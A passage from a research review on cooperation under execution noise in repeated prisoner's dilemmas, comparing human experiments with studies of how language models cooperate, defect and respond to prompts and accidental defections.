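Noise of 1/16 didn't reduce cooperation, but noise of 1/8 did. Cooperation rose most between the ratios of 1.5 and 2, when a cooperative equilibrium first became possible. The criterion based on the risk of playing TFT predicted behaviour poorly in these games, because it implied that the main rise would come between 2 and 2.5.

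People became much more lenient once defections could be accidents, and a calculation shows why. Suppose that 23% of players use ALLD, as Fudenberg and colleagues estimated for b/c = 4 and ε = 1/8, and that the rest intend to cooperate in the first two rounds. If Ben defects in round 1, there is a 68% chance that he meant to. But if he cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, there is a 77% chance that the defection was an accident.

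### Which strategies people used, and how well they did

Fudenberg and colleagues recorded each chosen move before the computer could flip it and applied SFEM to those choices. The table shows their estimates for the main strategies at b/c = 4. The last column shows what each strategy would earn per game at ε = 1/8, given the estimated mix of partners.

| Strategy | Share at ε = 0 | Share at ε = 1/16 | Share at ε = 1/8 | Expected earnings at ε = 1/8 |
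|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 24% | 0% | 6% | 28.1 |
| TFT | 14% | 4% | 7% | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0% | 24% | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 0% | 42% | 9% | 29.6 |
| GRIM | 15% | 3% | 4% | 24.0 |
| Lenient versions of GRIM | 16% | 9% | 16% | 27.9 to 29.2 |
| ALLD | 7% | 5% | 23% | 21.0 |

Some of the individual shares are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more, but the overall change is clearer. Lenient strategies made up 40% of play without noise and 82% at ε = 1/16. Most of them require more than one round of memory. A GTFT player, who needs only one, would look like a tit-for-three-tats player in these estimates. But when the researchers allowed for random forgiveness, they found that most leniency still came from longer memory. WSLS, which is favoured in many evolutionary models, had no detectable share in any of the treatments with ε = 1/8.

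Of the strategies people used, lenient ones earned the most at b/c ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. But their lead over TFT was small, with tit-for-two-tats earning about 2% more in the table. A player gained far more by giving up ALLD or GRIM than by choosing a lenient strategy over TFT. At b/c = 1.5, where cooperation was not an equilibrium, ALLD earned the most.

At b/c = 4, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of all rounds, even though this cost them money. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it paid, and that noise made their partners' intentions harder to read. Kindness doesn't seem to explain who was lenient, since players who gave away more money in a separate task were no more lenient than others.

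### Why errors and noise seem to have opposite effects

In Heidelberg, groups that made more errors used harsher strategies, but at Harvard, people became more lenient when the computer introduced errors. Proto and colleagues suggest that people may be more tolerant when they know a computer caused a defection. Punishing careless partners might make them more careful, but it can't change the computer's error rate.

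They also built an evolutionary model in which more frequent errors favour harsher strategies. Its main version includes only ALLD, GRIM and TFT, none of which is lenient, so it couldn't have predicted that people would respond to noise by waiting for a second defection. It may still help explain why ALLD rose from 5% to 23% at Harvard when noise doubled from 1/16 to 1/8, while leniency fell slightly.

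None of these experiments tests capability and execution noise together. The Warwick and Heidelberg studies imposed no noise, and the Harvard study didn't sort people by ability. The estimated error rates give a rough idea of how the two might combine. In the separated Heidelberg sessions, less able players made action errors 7.1% of the time, two and a half times the 2.8% for abler players. If the computer also flipped one move in eight, and the players' own error rates stayed the same, the observed rates of wrong moves would be 17.8% and 14.6%.

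Noise this heavy would hide much of the more able players' advantage in reliability, but they might gain by telling accidental defections from deliberate ones. Researchers could test this by running separated and mixed groups with and without noise, using payoffs that make exploitation worth attempting.

### What would have to hold for AI agents

The intelligence results would carry over to AI agents only if agents that score higher on the chosen measure of capability lapse less often from a cooperative plan, and if agents learn from one game to the next. Raven scores did not predict cooperation in the first round at either Warwick or Heidelberg, and the gap between higher and lower scorers opened only as people gained experience. An agent that starts every game with no memory is like a person playing for the first time.

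For the human results to apply to language models, disposition would have to stay roughly constant as capability rises. In the Warwick study, high and low scorers gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Language models with different training may differ more in disposition.

The success of leniency at Harvard depended on the other players. For an agent's leniency to succeed, the agent would need to understand that moves can go wrong, and enough of its partners would have to be cooperative. Like the people at Harvard, those partners would also have to mostly avoid exploiting its leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used at b/c = 2.5 and b/c = 4. At b/c = 2, defecting first and then playing a lenient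 version of GRIM would have beaten the best cooperative strategy by about 5%. Hardly anyone played this way, but an agent that can calculate the best reply to its partners might.

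## Language models when moves are carried out exactly

Most tests of cooperation in language models carry out every move as chosen, so they give a baseline for how capability relates to cooperation without execution noise. A model that gets better at maximising its points should cooperate less in a single prisoner's dilemma, but the same skill can favour cooperation in a repeated game with an uncertain end.

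### Reasoning in single games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers, with and without explicit reasoning. Each model played a one-round prisoner's dilemma and a one-round public goods game 100 times each. In the public goods game, four players decide whether to put their points into a shared fund, which doubles the total and splits it equally among them. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so a player earns more by keeping everything.

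| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Only the Claude comparison keeps the model the same. It shows the smallest change except for DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where V3 was already near the minimum. In the other pairs, differences in training may account for some of the drop.

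Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned by making it work through a series of steps before choosing. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which adds a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six defected throughout the one-shot games, regardless of size, and reasoning first no longer made a difference.

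In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models that their partner would change between rounds, which makes the game close to a series of single games. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people cooperate 28.5% of the time in that setting. A model might do this because it is disposed to be kind or because it hasn't worked out the payoffs. Either way, we can infer little from its behaviour in single games about how it would treat a partner it will meet again.

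### Reasoning models in groups

Even in a repeated game, o1 cooperated little. Li and Shirado had every possible four-member mix of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game. They told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", so the models couldn't calculate what future cooperation was worth. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated almost all the time and averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and averaged 740.

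In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. This exploitation became harder to sustain as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group's cooperation settled below 50%.

Reciprocity is harder in a group than between two players. Ann can punish Ben in the prisoner's dilemma by defecting, but a group member who stops contributing also hurts the members who did contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* used a game that avoids this problem by letting agents join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another individually. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents had 20 tokens each to keep or contribute to a fund that multiplied contributions by 1.6. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything,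 and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

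All the reasoning models contributed less than all the others. Yet o3-mini, the only model tested at several reasoning settings, contributed more when it reasoned more. The gap between the two kinds of model may therefore come from how developers trained them rather than from the reasoning itself. (Contributions at the highest setting varied widely, so the increase is uncertain.)

The extra contributions did not make o3-mini better off. At higher settings it used more punishment relative to reward, and each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target. This probably explains why its payoff could fall below the 40 tokens that a group of complete free-riders would earn.

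### Repeated games between the same players

The models that defected in every one-shot game also played repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues set a fixed probability of another round and paired every model with every other. Repetition produced cooperation, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed between rounds. Binding contracts and a mediator that could play on the models' behalf worked better than repetition. Under these arrangements, the models usually gave their own payoff as at least part of the reason for their decisions, so their cooperation doesn't seem to depend on kindness.

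Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if successful models became more common. This process favours defectors in a single game, but it significantly raised cooperation when the game was repeated or when one of the other arrangements applied. No individual model became more capable in these simulations, but the results show that pressure to earn more points can increase cooperation when partners can respond to what a model does.

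In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) studied what strategies models follow by asking for each decision separately instead of having the models play. They described the previous round, asked for the next move, and repeated each question 50 times. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they told the models only that the interaction would last "several rounds". In the table, as before, the model's own move comes first.

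| Model | Cooperates in round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | WSLS |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | One-round version of GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | GTFT |

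All five models keep up mutual cooperation, and they differ mainly in how they respond to defection. After mutual defection, Claude always returned to cooperation, GPT-4o never did, Gemini did 42% of the time, and Llama did 56% of the time. If each model played a copy of itself without noise, all the pairs would therefore look almost equally cooperative, but a single accidental defection could reveal the differences between models.

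The models may have learned these strategies from the large published literature on the game. Pal and colleagues tried to limit this by calling the moves L and R and leaving the game unnamed, but they kept its best-known payoffs, which a model could recognise. They also asked for less-studied strategies that respond to the last two rounds. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced fully cooperative equilibria with these strategies, but Gemini and Llama did not.

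### Adjusting to the length of the game

A player who understands the repeated game should cooperate less readily when it is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues tested whether models do this by telling them the chance that the game would end after each round, which ranged from 1% to 50%. Claude played Forgiver and Llama played GRIM at every value. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after it had exploited its partner and after mutual defection. Anwar and Georgalos describe an earlier study in which models cooperated often but largely ignored both the chance that the game would continue and the reward.

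Judged by whether they produced a Nash equilibrium, GPT-5 and Gemini looked worse than the models that adapted less. Neither produced one at any of the stated probabilities of the game ending, while Llama did at all of them and GPT-4o did at all but the highest.

Failing this test can matter very little, as Claude's strategy shows. Forgiver, like WSLS, cooperates with ALLD in every other round, so ALLD averages 3 points per round, as much as a steady cooperator, but gets the higher payoff first. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, ALLD earns 301 points on average against Forgiver, and a steady cooperator earns 300. With a 50% chance, ALLD earns 7.3 and the cooperator 6, so Claude's failure to adjust becomes a real weakness only in short games.

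Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the models' generation and the length of the game. Two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten programmed strategies played one another in matches of up to 30 rounds. There were five phases, and the players that scored better in one phase became more common in the next. The basic models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the advanced ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The prompt stated the chance of the match ending and told every model to maximise its total score.

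| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini, basic → advanced | OpenAI, basic → advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% → 85% | 81% → 88% |
| 25% | 47% → 77% | 80% → 87% |
| 75% | advanced only: 2% | advanced only: 96% |

The advanced models cooperated more than the basic ones at both longer lengths. Gemini's extra cooperation raised its average score against WSLS from 29.3 to 37.7 points per match. Against GRIM, Gemini cooperated slightly more but scored less, which the researchers attribute to the random length of matches.

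When the game has a 75% chance of ending after each move, δ is 0.25, and steady cooperation cannot be an equilibrium with these payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched almost completely to defection, and its copies grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. Their average scores were close, at 2.21 points a move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, but selection depended on how each player did in each phase.

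Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore cooperated more than its predecessor when future rounds mattered and hardly at all when they didn't. We would expect this pattern from a better strategist, but GPT-4o mini did not show it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of partners changed between phases, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance or to different partners.

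### Longer histories

*The Memory Curse* tested seven open models playing copies of themselves in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models were told that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should aim for high long-term rewards, and the games lasted up to 500 rounds. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew to 80 rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10.

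In a trust game, Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time when shown two past rounds and 10% when shown 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

Few of these declines happened in the prisoner's dilemma. The study describes six of its seven models as consistent cooperators there, but it also describes one of them, Mistral 7B, as declining in all four games. The clearest exception is GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation collapsed with a longer history. The larger GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating, which suggests that greater capability can protect against this collapse, at least in this model family.

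These models could defect without outside noise, because the software adds some randomness when it picks their words. If a model can see only the last two rounds, a random defection and the retaliation for it soon drop out of the prompt, so the short memory forces the model to forgive. If it can see 80 rounds, those defections stay in the prompt and can lead to more.

To separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, the researchers replaced the real record with invented cooperative rounds and kept the prompt the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the models had been responding to the defections in the real record, not just losing track of a long prompt. The decline in cooperation tended to be smaller when the models answered without reasoning first.

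The researchers then trained Mistral 7B further on explanations that looked ahead to long-term results. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points, depending on the game, while its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding changed little. Nearly all the training explanations (98%) ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in addition to learning to look ahead.

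### Exploiting a predictable partner

A model that cooperates with its copies may still take advantage of a partner that never retaliates. Das and Dube (2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM or a player that chose at random. The prompt said there was a good chance of another round but didn't name the game or the partner's strategy. The model could see the last ten rounds.

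Against ALLC, the model usually worked out that its partner always cooperated, and then started defecting. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. Das and Dube stopped the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked which strategy it thought its partner was using and which move it would make itself. Its belief about the partner tended to settle before its choice of move. In one round they examined closely, it switched to defection within about five sentences of becoming confident that it was facing ALLC.

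The same model did badly against TFT, where mutual cooperation would have earned it more. In almost half of the rounds, it finished its reasoning with the wrong idea of its partner's strategy, often mistaking it for ALLD. In 95% of those rounds, it had considered the right strategy and then abandoned it. The model's own defections made the mistake harder to correct. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, the visible record is the same whether the partner is TFT, GRIM or ALLD, and the model could only distinguish TFT from the other two by trying to cooperate.

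Better recognition of partners would thus have led this model to cooperate more with TFT and to exploit ALLC sooner. Its average cooperation across a mixed group of partners could rise or fall, depending on which kind was more common.

Outcomes also depend on how well partners defend themselves. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated Willis and colleagues' experiment with newer models, which again wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The table shows the results when each model's aggressive strategies played its neutral ones without noise.

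| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive side cooperates | Neutral side cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Two players earn equal payoffs when they cooperate equally often, so the aggressive strategies gained almost nothing over their neutral partners. In the original experiment, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies had finished well ahead of its neutral ones. The newer neutral strategies lost much less payoff to aggressive ones, though without noise they never had to handle accidental defections.

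### Developers, generations and size

Affonso tested 25 models and found that cooperation did not change in the same direction for every developer as models became newer and larger. This suggests that capability is not the main influence on cooperation. In his cooperation games, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares models of similar size across generations.

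| Model line | Cooperation, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3% → GPT-4.1 38.5% → GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1% → GPT-5 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3% → 2.5 28.5% → 3 56.8% |

Both companies' models presumably became more capable over this period, but cooperation fell in one company's models and rose in the other's. Across all 25 models, scores on games that test several steps of strategic reasoning ranged only from 0.54 to 0.90, and coordination scores from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso concludes that the models have converged on competitive skill but not on cooperation.

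He finds that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. But the developer is still a poor predictor of how much its next model will cooperate. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. The results suggest that something in each model's training matters a great deal, and companies change their training from one release to the next.

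Size had a more consistent effect in some families. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini slightly more than GPT-5 Nano. Anthropic's four largest models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, compared with about 39% for its smaller Haiku models, although easier partners explain part of that gap, as the earlier comparison of Opus and Haiku showed. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash cooperated equally often.

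The average rates also don't show how selective a model is. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was low partly because it met defectors and rarely forgave them. A model that had the same average but ignored its partner's moves would be far easier to exploit and far less useful to cooperate with.

Some of Affonso's rates are less certain than others because the number of games per model ranged from 56 to 616. The newest models in his and the other studies here include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperation has shifted sharply between releases, so these figures may not hold for later models.

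### Games with a known last round

Affonso told his models how many rounds they would play, which makes low cooperation hard to interpret. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, which could mean that it followed backward induction all the way to the first round or that it treated each round as a separate game. Affonso favours the second explanation. Running the same games with an uncertain end would help to test it, since a good strategist should then become more willing to cooperate.

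The tenth and last round is easier to interpret because nobody can retaliate afterward, so defecting scores higher against any partner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, at least 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, although he can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction. The fall from 100% to 57% may not reflect the approaching end of the game, because some of their partners were programmed to defect, and a model that reciprocates would stop cooperating with them in any round.

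Pal and colleagues found a similar split among five models that played one another for ten rounds and knew which round was last. Only GPT-5 defected, and it did so in the last round of every game. The other models cooperated throughout, giving up the 2 extra points that a last-round defection would have earned against a cooperating partner. Cooperation did not unravel backward from the last round, so in these games the more capable reasoner exploited its partners only once per game, when they could no longer retaliate.

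GPT-4, an earlier model, was much less restrained. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), it played ten rounds against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the researchers told it in advance what the partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its points. When they told it instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

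### How much the prompt matters

That one added sentence changed GPT-4's play completely, and newer models are also sensitive to their prompts. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of four models play ten-round games in pairs, with 30 games per condition. They gave each model a strategic persona and varied how the prompt presented it, such as in plain or descriptive form, without changing the persona itself. They separately varied how the prompt described the game and how it laid out the history. The table shows the largest change in cooperation each variation produced, in percentage points.

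| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

(The two Gemini figures for the game's description and the history's layout were not statistically significant.)

GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98% with the plain persona to 23% with the descriptive one. The effects on GPT-5.2 and Claude are larger than the 70-point range across Affonso's 25 models. Most of the studies above used no persona, so the smaller effects in the other two rows better indicate how much wording could have shifted their results. Effects of that size could reorder models with similar cooperation rates, but they could hardly produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6.

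Interaction between models can magnify the effect of a small difference in wording. The same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. If a prompt makes both players slightly quicker to defect, each also gives the other more defections to respond to. For DeepSeek, however, interaction reduced the difference.

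Huynh and colleagues found that models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. Even pairs of GPT-4o or Mistral agents described as cooperative strongly favoured defection in Vietnamese. The models' ability to work out the game could also differ between languages, so the shift may not be purely a change of disposition.

A model's beliefs about its partner can have a similar influence. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. Cooperating looks better to a player who expects their partner to make the same choice, even in a single game. High cooperation between copies may therefore overstate how much a model would cooperate with other partners.

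Instructions to maximise points need care because many experiments include them. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to a prompt that already described the final reward as the total number of points. The addition should have made little difference, but Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched almost completely to ALLD. Two players using ALLD would each earn 1 point a round, compared with about 3 under their original strategies.

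The three models seem to have taken the sentence as a call to compete, which would have lowered their scores. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 kept strategies that sustain mutual cooperation. All five models switched to ALLD when told explicitly to exploit the other agent as much as possible.

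## Language models when moves can go wrong

Most of the direct evidence on language models under execution noise comes from an experiment that Willis and colleagues published in January 2025. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies in advance, GPT-4o turned all of them into computer code, and the code, not the models, chose the moves during the matches.

### Strategies written in advance

The researchers asked each model for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three prompts. The default prompt described the game and the attitude. The refine prompt also made the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it. The prose prompt described a situation with the same incentives in ordinary language, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and only then asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of attitude and prompt,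 or 225 in total.

Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy matches, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Model and prompt | Two cooperative strategies, no noise | Two cooperative strategies, with noise | Aggressive against cooperative, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.17 and 1.69 |
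| GPT-4o, refine | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.47 and 2.37 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.53 and 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 1.45 and 1.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.02 and 1.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 2.64 | 2.51 | 2.42 and 2.19 |

Some loss is unavoidable, because even two players who always intend to cooperate average only 2.89 points at this noise level. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies lost 0.38 points, about 0.11 from the accidents themselves and the rest from how the strategies responded to them. Claude's cooperative strategies lost 0.92 points, about 0.81 of which came from their responses.

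Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies broadly followed TFT. In a long game, two TFT players average 2.25 points at any noise level, and two GTFT players with g = 1/3 would average about 2.74 at this noise level. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged close to 2.74. Claude's averaged less than 2.25, so at least some of them must have punished defections more harshly than TFT does. Willis and colleagues infer from Claude's score that both players defected in about half of all rounds, but the payoffs imply a somewhat lower share, between 31% and 42%.

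With the prose prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies lost only 0.13 points when noise was added. The researchers suggest that a realistic scenario helped the model allow for accidental aggression. But the prose prompt also made strategies with different attitudes behave almost alike, and its cooperative strategies earned less than the default ones without noise.

Claude's strategies often compared their own total payoff with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's didn't. This isn't necessarily a weakness under noise, since cumulative reciprocity makes a similar comparison and recovers well from errors. Nobody has tested which feature of Claude's strategies caused their losses.

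Aggressive strategies often outscored their cooperative partners in these matches, but in every row of the table they scored less than a cooperative strategy would have scored against the same partners.

### Why aggressive populations became more common

The researchers also simulated what would happen if successful attitudes spread. Each simulation had 12 players, each with one attitude. Everyone played everyone else, and for each match, each player used a strategy drawn at random from those with their attitude. The simulation then copied one player, favouring those with higher total payoffs, and the copy replaced a random player. This process repeated until only one attitude was left.

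Some populations began with four players of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive players and two of each of the other two attitudes. If payoffs made no difference, aggression would take over in 33% of the balanced populations and 67% of the mostly aggressive ones.

The table covers five of the six combinations of model and prompt, and each figure is based on 100 simulations. The last column shows how much less an aggressive player would earn than a cooperative one at the start, calculated from the published average payoffs.

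| Strategies | Starting population | Aggression takes over, no noise → noise | Aggressive player's shortfall, no noise → noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | Balanced | 14% → 16% | 16% → 12% |
| GPT-4o, default | Mostly aggressive | 66% → 59% | 0% → 9% |
| GPT-4o, refine | Balanced | 19% → 28% | 12% → 5% |
| GPT-4o, refine | Mostly aggressive | 49% → 63% | 12% → 6% |
| GPT-4o, prose | Balanced | 13% → 23% | 17% → 6% |
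| GPT-4o, prose | Mostly aggressive | 35% → 60% | 17% → 5% |
| Claude, default | Balanced | 4% → 15% | 39% → 19% |
| Claude, default | Mostly aggressive | 36% → 41% | 18% → 10% |
| Claude, refine | Balanced | 16% → 37% | 19% → 1% |
| Claude, refine | Mostly aggressive | 50% → 60% | 14% → 1% |

Noise raised the aggressive share in nine of these ten cases. The exception is GPT-4o's default strategies in a mostly aggressive population. (With 100 simulations, changes of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance.)

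Willis and colleagues conjecture that noise masks aggression, so that restrained aggression may go unpunished.

The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation for most of the change. Noise lowered cooperative players' payoffs, which reduced the advantage that had kept aggression from spreading. Claude's refine strategies show this most clearly. In the balanced population, an aggressive player's average stayed at about 2.0 points when the researchers added noise, while a cooperative player's fell from 2.5 to 2.1. With such a small difference in payoffs, selection had little effect, and aggression took over about as often as it would by chance.

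The same reasoning explains the exception. Without noise, GPT-4o's default aggressive strategies did better against one another than the cooperative ones did against them, so aggressive players were not worse off in a mostly aggressive population. Noise removed that advantage, and the aggressive share of the population fell.

The prose strategies fit the masking conjecture better. Against GPT-4o's cooperative strategies, the aggressive side's average rose from 2.29 points to 2.53 when moves could flip, while its partners' average stayed at about 2.1, so the aggressive side was defecting more often relative to its partners than before. To confirm masking as the cause, researchers would have to show that the partners forgave deliberate defections because these looked like accidents.

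### Why this experiment shows no trend with capability

GPT-4o maintained more cooperation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under noise, but two models are too few to establish a trend. They come from different developers, and neither is clearly a more capable version of the other. The prompt also mattered nearly as much as the model. Switching from the default prompt to the prose prompt raised the payoff of Claude's cooperative pairs by 0.44 points, while the gap between the models under the default prompt was 0.55. Each tournament used strategies from only one model, so a stronger model never faced a weaker one.

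Both models are also old. When other researchers repeated the experiment with newer models in 2026, aggressive strategies had almost no advantage over neutral ones in noiseless matches, so the balance between the two, which noise might change, is already different.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers uses newer models but leaves out noise. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 9,216 strategies for three group games of 20 rounds. Half were meant to serve the group and half the individual player. When the researchers simulated users copying whichever setup earned more, selfish strategies dominated in groups of 64, and total payoffs fell to between 4% and 23% of the possible range, compared with between 57% and 91% in groups of four.

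Players in these games saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. With execution noise, they would not know who had defected or whether the defection was deliberate, so they could not use contrite strategies or targeted retaliation.

### Move-by-move play

No published experiment seems to have had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma one move at a time while a computer randomly flipped some of their moves. Several experiments come close. Akata and colleagues tested how GPT-4 responded to a single scripted defection, and *Nicer Than Humans* had models play opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. An opponent who cooperates 90% of the time is indistinguishable from an ALLC player with ε = 0.1. But such an opponent never retaliates and the model's own moves never flip, so the test can show whether a model forgives defections but not whether two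 players can stop retaliating against each other.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) did change models' moves during play. Their game was a stag hunt for groups. In the main version, five copies of one model chose in turn between Stag and Hare. Stag earned 4 points if at least three agents chose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always earned 2. The computer picked one to four agents at the start and reversed every move they made. It also had the model write a new justification to match each reversed move. The other agents saw only the altered version, and no agent knew about the changes.

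The researchers recorded both the chosen and the altered moves. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when one agent's moves were reversed and 12% of the time when four agents' moves were reversed. In the four-agent case, the agents' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time, so the reversals directly caused most of the drop. If three agents' moves are reversed, the hunt fails even when all five choose Stag, because only two Stag moves remain.

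The agents whose moves went through unchanged chose Stag less often as the reversals increased, but perhaps not enough. When three agents' moves were reversed, they averaged 1.70 points, less than the 2 they could have earned by always playing Hare. More capable agents might have noticed this and cooperated less.

Liu and colleagues also compared the choices of seven models with rules that prescribe Stag only when the visible moves make success likely enough. Several models matched these rules at least 86% of the time, while the small Llama 3.1 8B matched them about 62% of the time. Llama's lower rate may reflect weaker play in general, as Liu and colleagues note. Their design had no matching games without reversals to test this.

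Permanent reversal also gives a player less reason to forgive than execution noise does. A cooperative agent whose moves always flip looks like a consistent Hare player, so waiting for it to return to cooperation is pointless. With random noise, a cooperative partner's next move will probably be cooperative again.

### When better inference makes cooperation collapse

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) varies both an ability and the noise rate, though its players are small learning programs rather than language models. They play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One kind of agent uses the known noise rate to estimate what its partner intended, while the other relies only on the moves it sees. Each kind played against a copy of itself, TFT and WSLS for 5,000 rounds at six noise rates from 0 to 0.25.

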